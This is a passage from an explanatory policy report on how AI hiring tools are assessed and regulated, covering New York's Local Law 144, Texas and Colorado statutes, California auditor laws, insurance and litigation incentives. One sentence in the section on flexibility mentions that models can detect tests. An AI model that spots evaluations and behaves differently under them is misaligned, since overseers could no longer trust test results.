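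Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The city had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Consumer Reports' *New Research*, based on a study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits even when employers publish them.

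An employer that considers only money may reasonably ignore such a law. Suppose an audit costs $10,000, the fines for skipping it would total $20,000, and the city has a 2% chance of noticing. The expected fine is 0.02 × $20,000, or $400. The city could raise the fines or catch more employers, but if the fines stayed at $20,000, it would have to catch half of those who skip the audit before the expected fine equaled the cost of the audit.

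The city promised improvements after the Comptroller's report, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Until it makes them, Local Law 144 mainly provides evidence about duties that hardly anyone enforces, and little about what a well-funded regulator could achieve.

### What gives a voluntary assessment force

Buyers have the most direct influence on a small vendor, because they can refuse to pay. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large companies could count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a supplier's favour when awarding contracts. A large employer buying the ranking tool could go further and make part of the price depend on a retest that it commissions. But employers mostly want to save time, and a tool that unfairly ranks some applicants low may save as much time as a fair one, so they may not press the vendor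 to test for fairness.

Insurance encourages assessment only if a good assessment changes the price or the cover. If the vendor pays €10,000 a year for liability insurance, a 20% discount for an outside assessment would save it €2,000, which wouldn't pay for much testing. An insurer that refused to cover an untested hiring tool would have more influence, especially if customers required the vendor to be insured. But insurers have little reason to insist on testing while so few rejected applicants know enough to sue.

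Lawsuits can give companies a financial reason to test their products, and people have started to sue vendors as well as employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in May 2025 provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue age discrimination claims together against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. Losing one such case could cost a vendor far more than years of testing.

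The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, because a record that the vendor knew about a shortlisting gap and sold the tool anyway would help the applicants' lawyers. A company lawyer might therefore advise the vendor not to test. That advice is risky, since the gap exists whether or not the vendor measures it. Because lawyers may give it anyway, legal protection for companies that test could be useful.

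Publicity works best when an outsider runs the test and names the companies, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face analysis software. In September 2026, California passed two laws that may make outside reports more trustworthy. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. A purely voluntary assessment of the ranking tool may not be covered.

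### Legal rewards in Texas and Colorado

Some US states have tried to reward companies that follow NIST's framework. Texas's reward is narrower than it first sounds, and Colorado has dropped its own.

| Question | Texas, since January 2026 | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company assess risks? | No | No |
| What does following NIST earn? | A defence for violations found through internal review | Nothing specific |
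| Does the act itself ban unintended discrimination? | No | No, but other laws may |
| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| How long does a company have to fix a violation? | 60 days | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The Texas law bans a few uses of AI, including developing or using a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Fines run from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it couldn't, with more for each day a violation continues. A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025).

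A company that discovers a violation through testing or red teaming gets the same defence without following any framework, so the framework adds less than it seems to. As written, the defence depends on how the company found the violation and doesn't require the company to fix it, though a court might read it more strictly. The defence would also rarely matter for the ranking tool, which marks down career breaks because of its training data. Under the Texas law, unequal results alone don't prove intent, so the vendor would need no defence to it, but other discrimination laws would still apply.

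Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, would have given employers a clearer reward for following the NIST framework. They would have had to take reasonable care when using AI for important decisions, and could have demonstrated it with a risk management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). But Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version drops the duty of care, annual impact assessments, required risk management programme and special legal defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

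Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers tools that rank people for jobs. The vendor must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, training data, and known limitations and risks. Employers must tell applicants about the tool, explain its role within 30 days of rejecting them, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

The word "known" gives vendors a reason not to test their tools. A vendor has to disclose that its tool ranks dyslexic applicants too low if it finds this out, but may have nothing to disclose if it never checks. Texas law at least protects companies that look for problems.

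In Colorado, liability restores some of the pressure on the vendor. If the ranking tool leads to unlawful discrimination when employers use it as advertised, the vendor can be liable for its share of the fault. A contract that makes the employer cover that share is void. Complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim, so the vendor's best reason to test is to avoid discriminating.

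As of 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). In May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The attorney general has said that enforcement will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

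### Flexibility or duties

Companies that volunteer can try different methods and drop those that don't work. Wang and colleagues add that these companies can aim for more than minimising legal risk, and can use one approach in countries with different laws. The freedom to change methods matters while the science is immature. If a law had required the best language-model tests of 2023, companies might still be running tests that today's models pass easily or can detect as tests. The audits prescribed by New York's law leave out disability, which is a smaller example of the same problem.

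Business groups also worry about cost. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost. Crenshaw also wants companies to have at least a year to comply after the rules are final. The Business Software Alliance opposed California's laws because they could add another set of standards. The paperwork would burden a firm with 15 employees more than it would Microsoft, which can spread the work over hundreds of products.

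The main argument for making assessment a legal duty is that the companies with the most to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Careful companies also pay for testing that their competitors skip, and may lose sales to a cheaper tool. A duty that applies to every company removes that disadvantage if it is enforced.

Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or compulsory approaches to AI work better. The case for flexibility seems strongest for test methods, which are still changing, and weakest for disclosure. A law could let the ranking tool's vendor choose how to measure the shortlisting gap while requiring it to publish the limit it set, the result and the version it tested. Wang and colleagues could then have scored companies on their published results, and New York's inspectors would have had those results to check.

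Even a simple duty needs staff to enforce it. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's office to carry out its new law in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. From January 2028, the office must report each year how many cases it has brought and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time.
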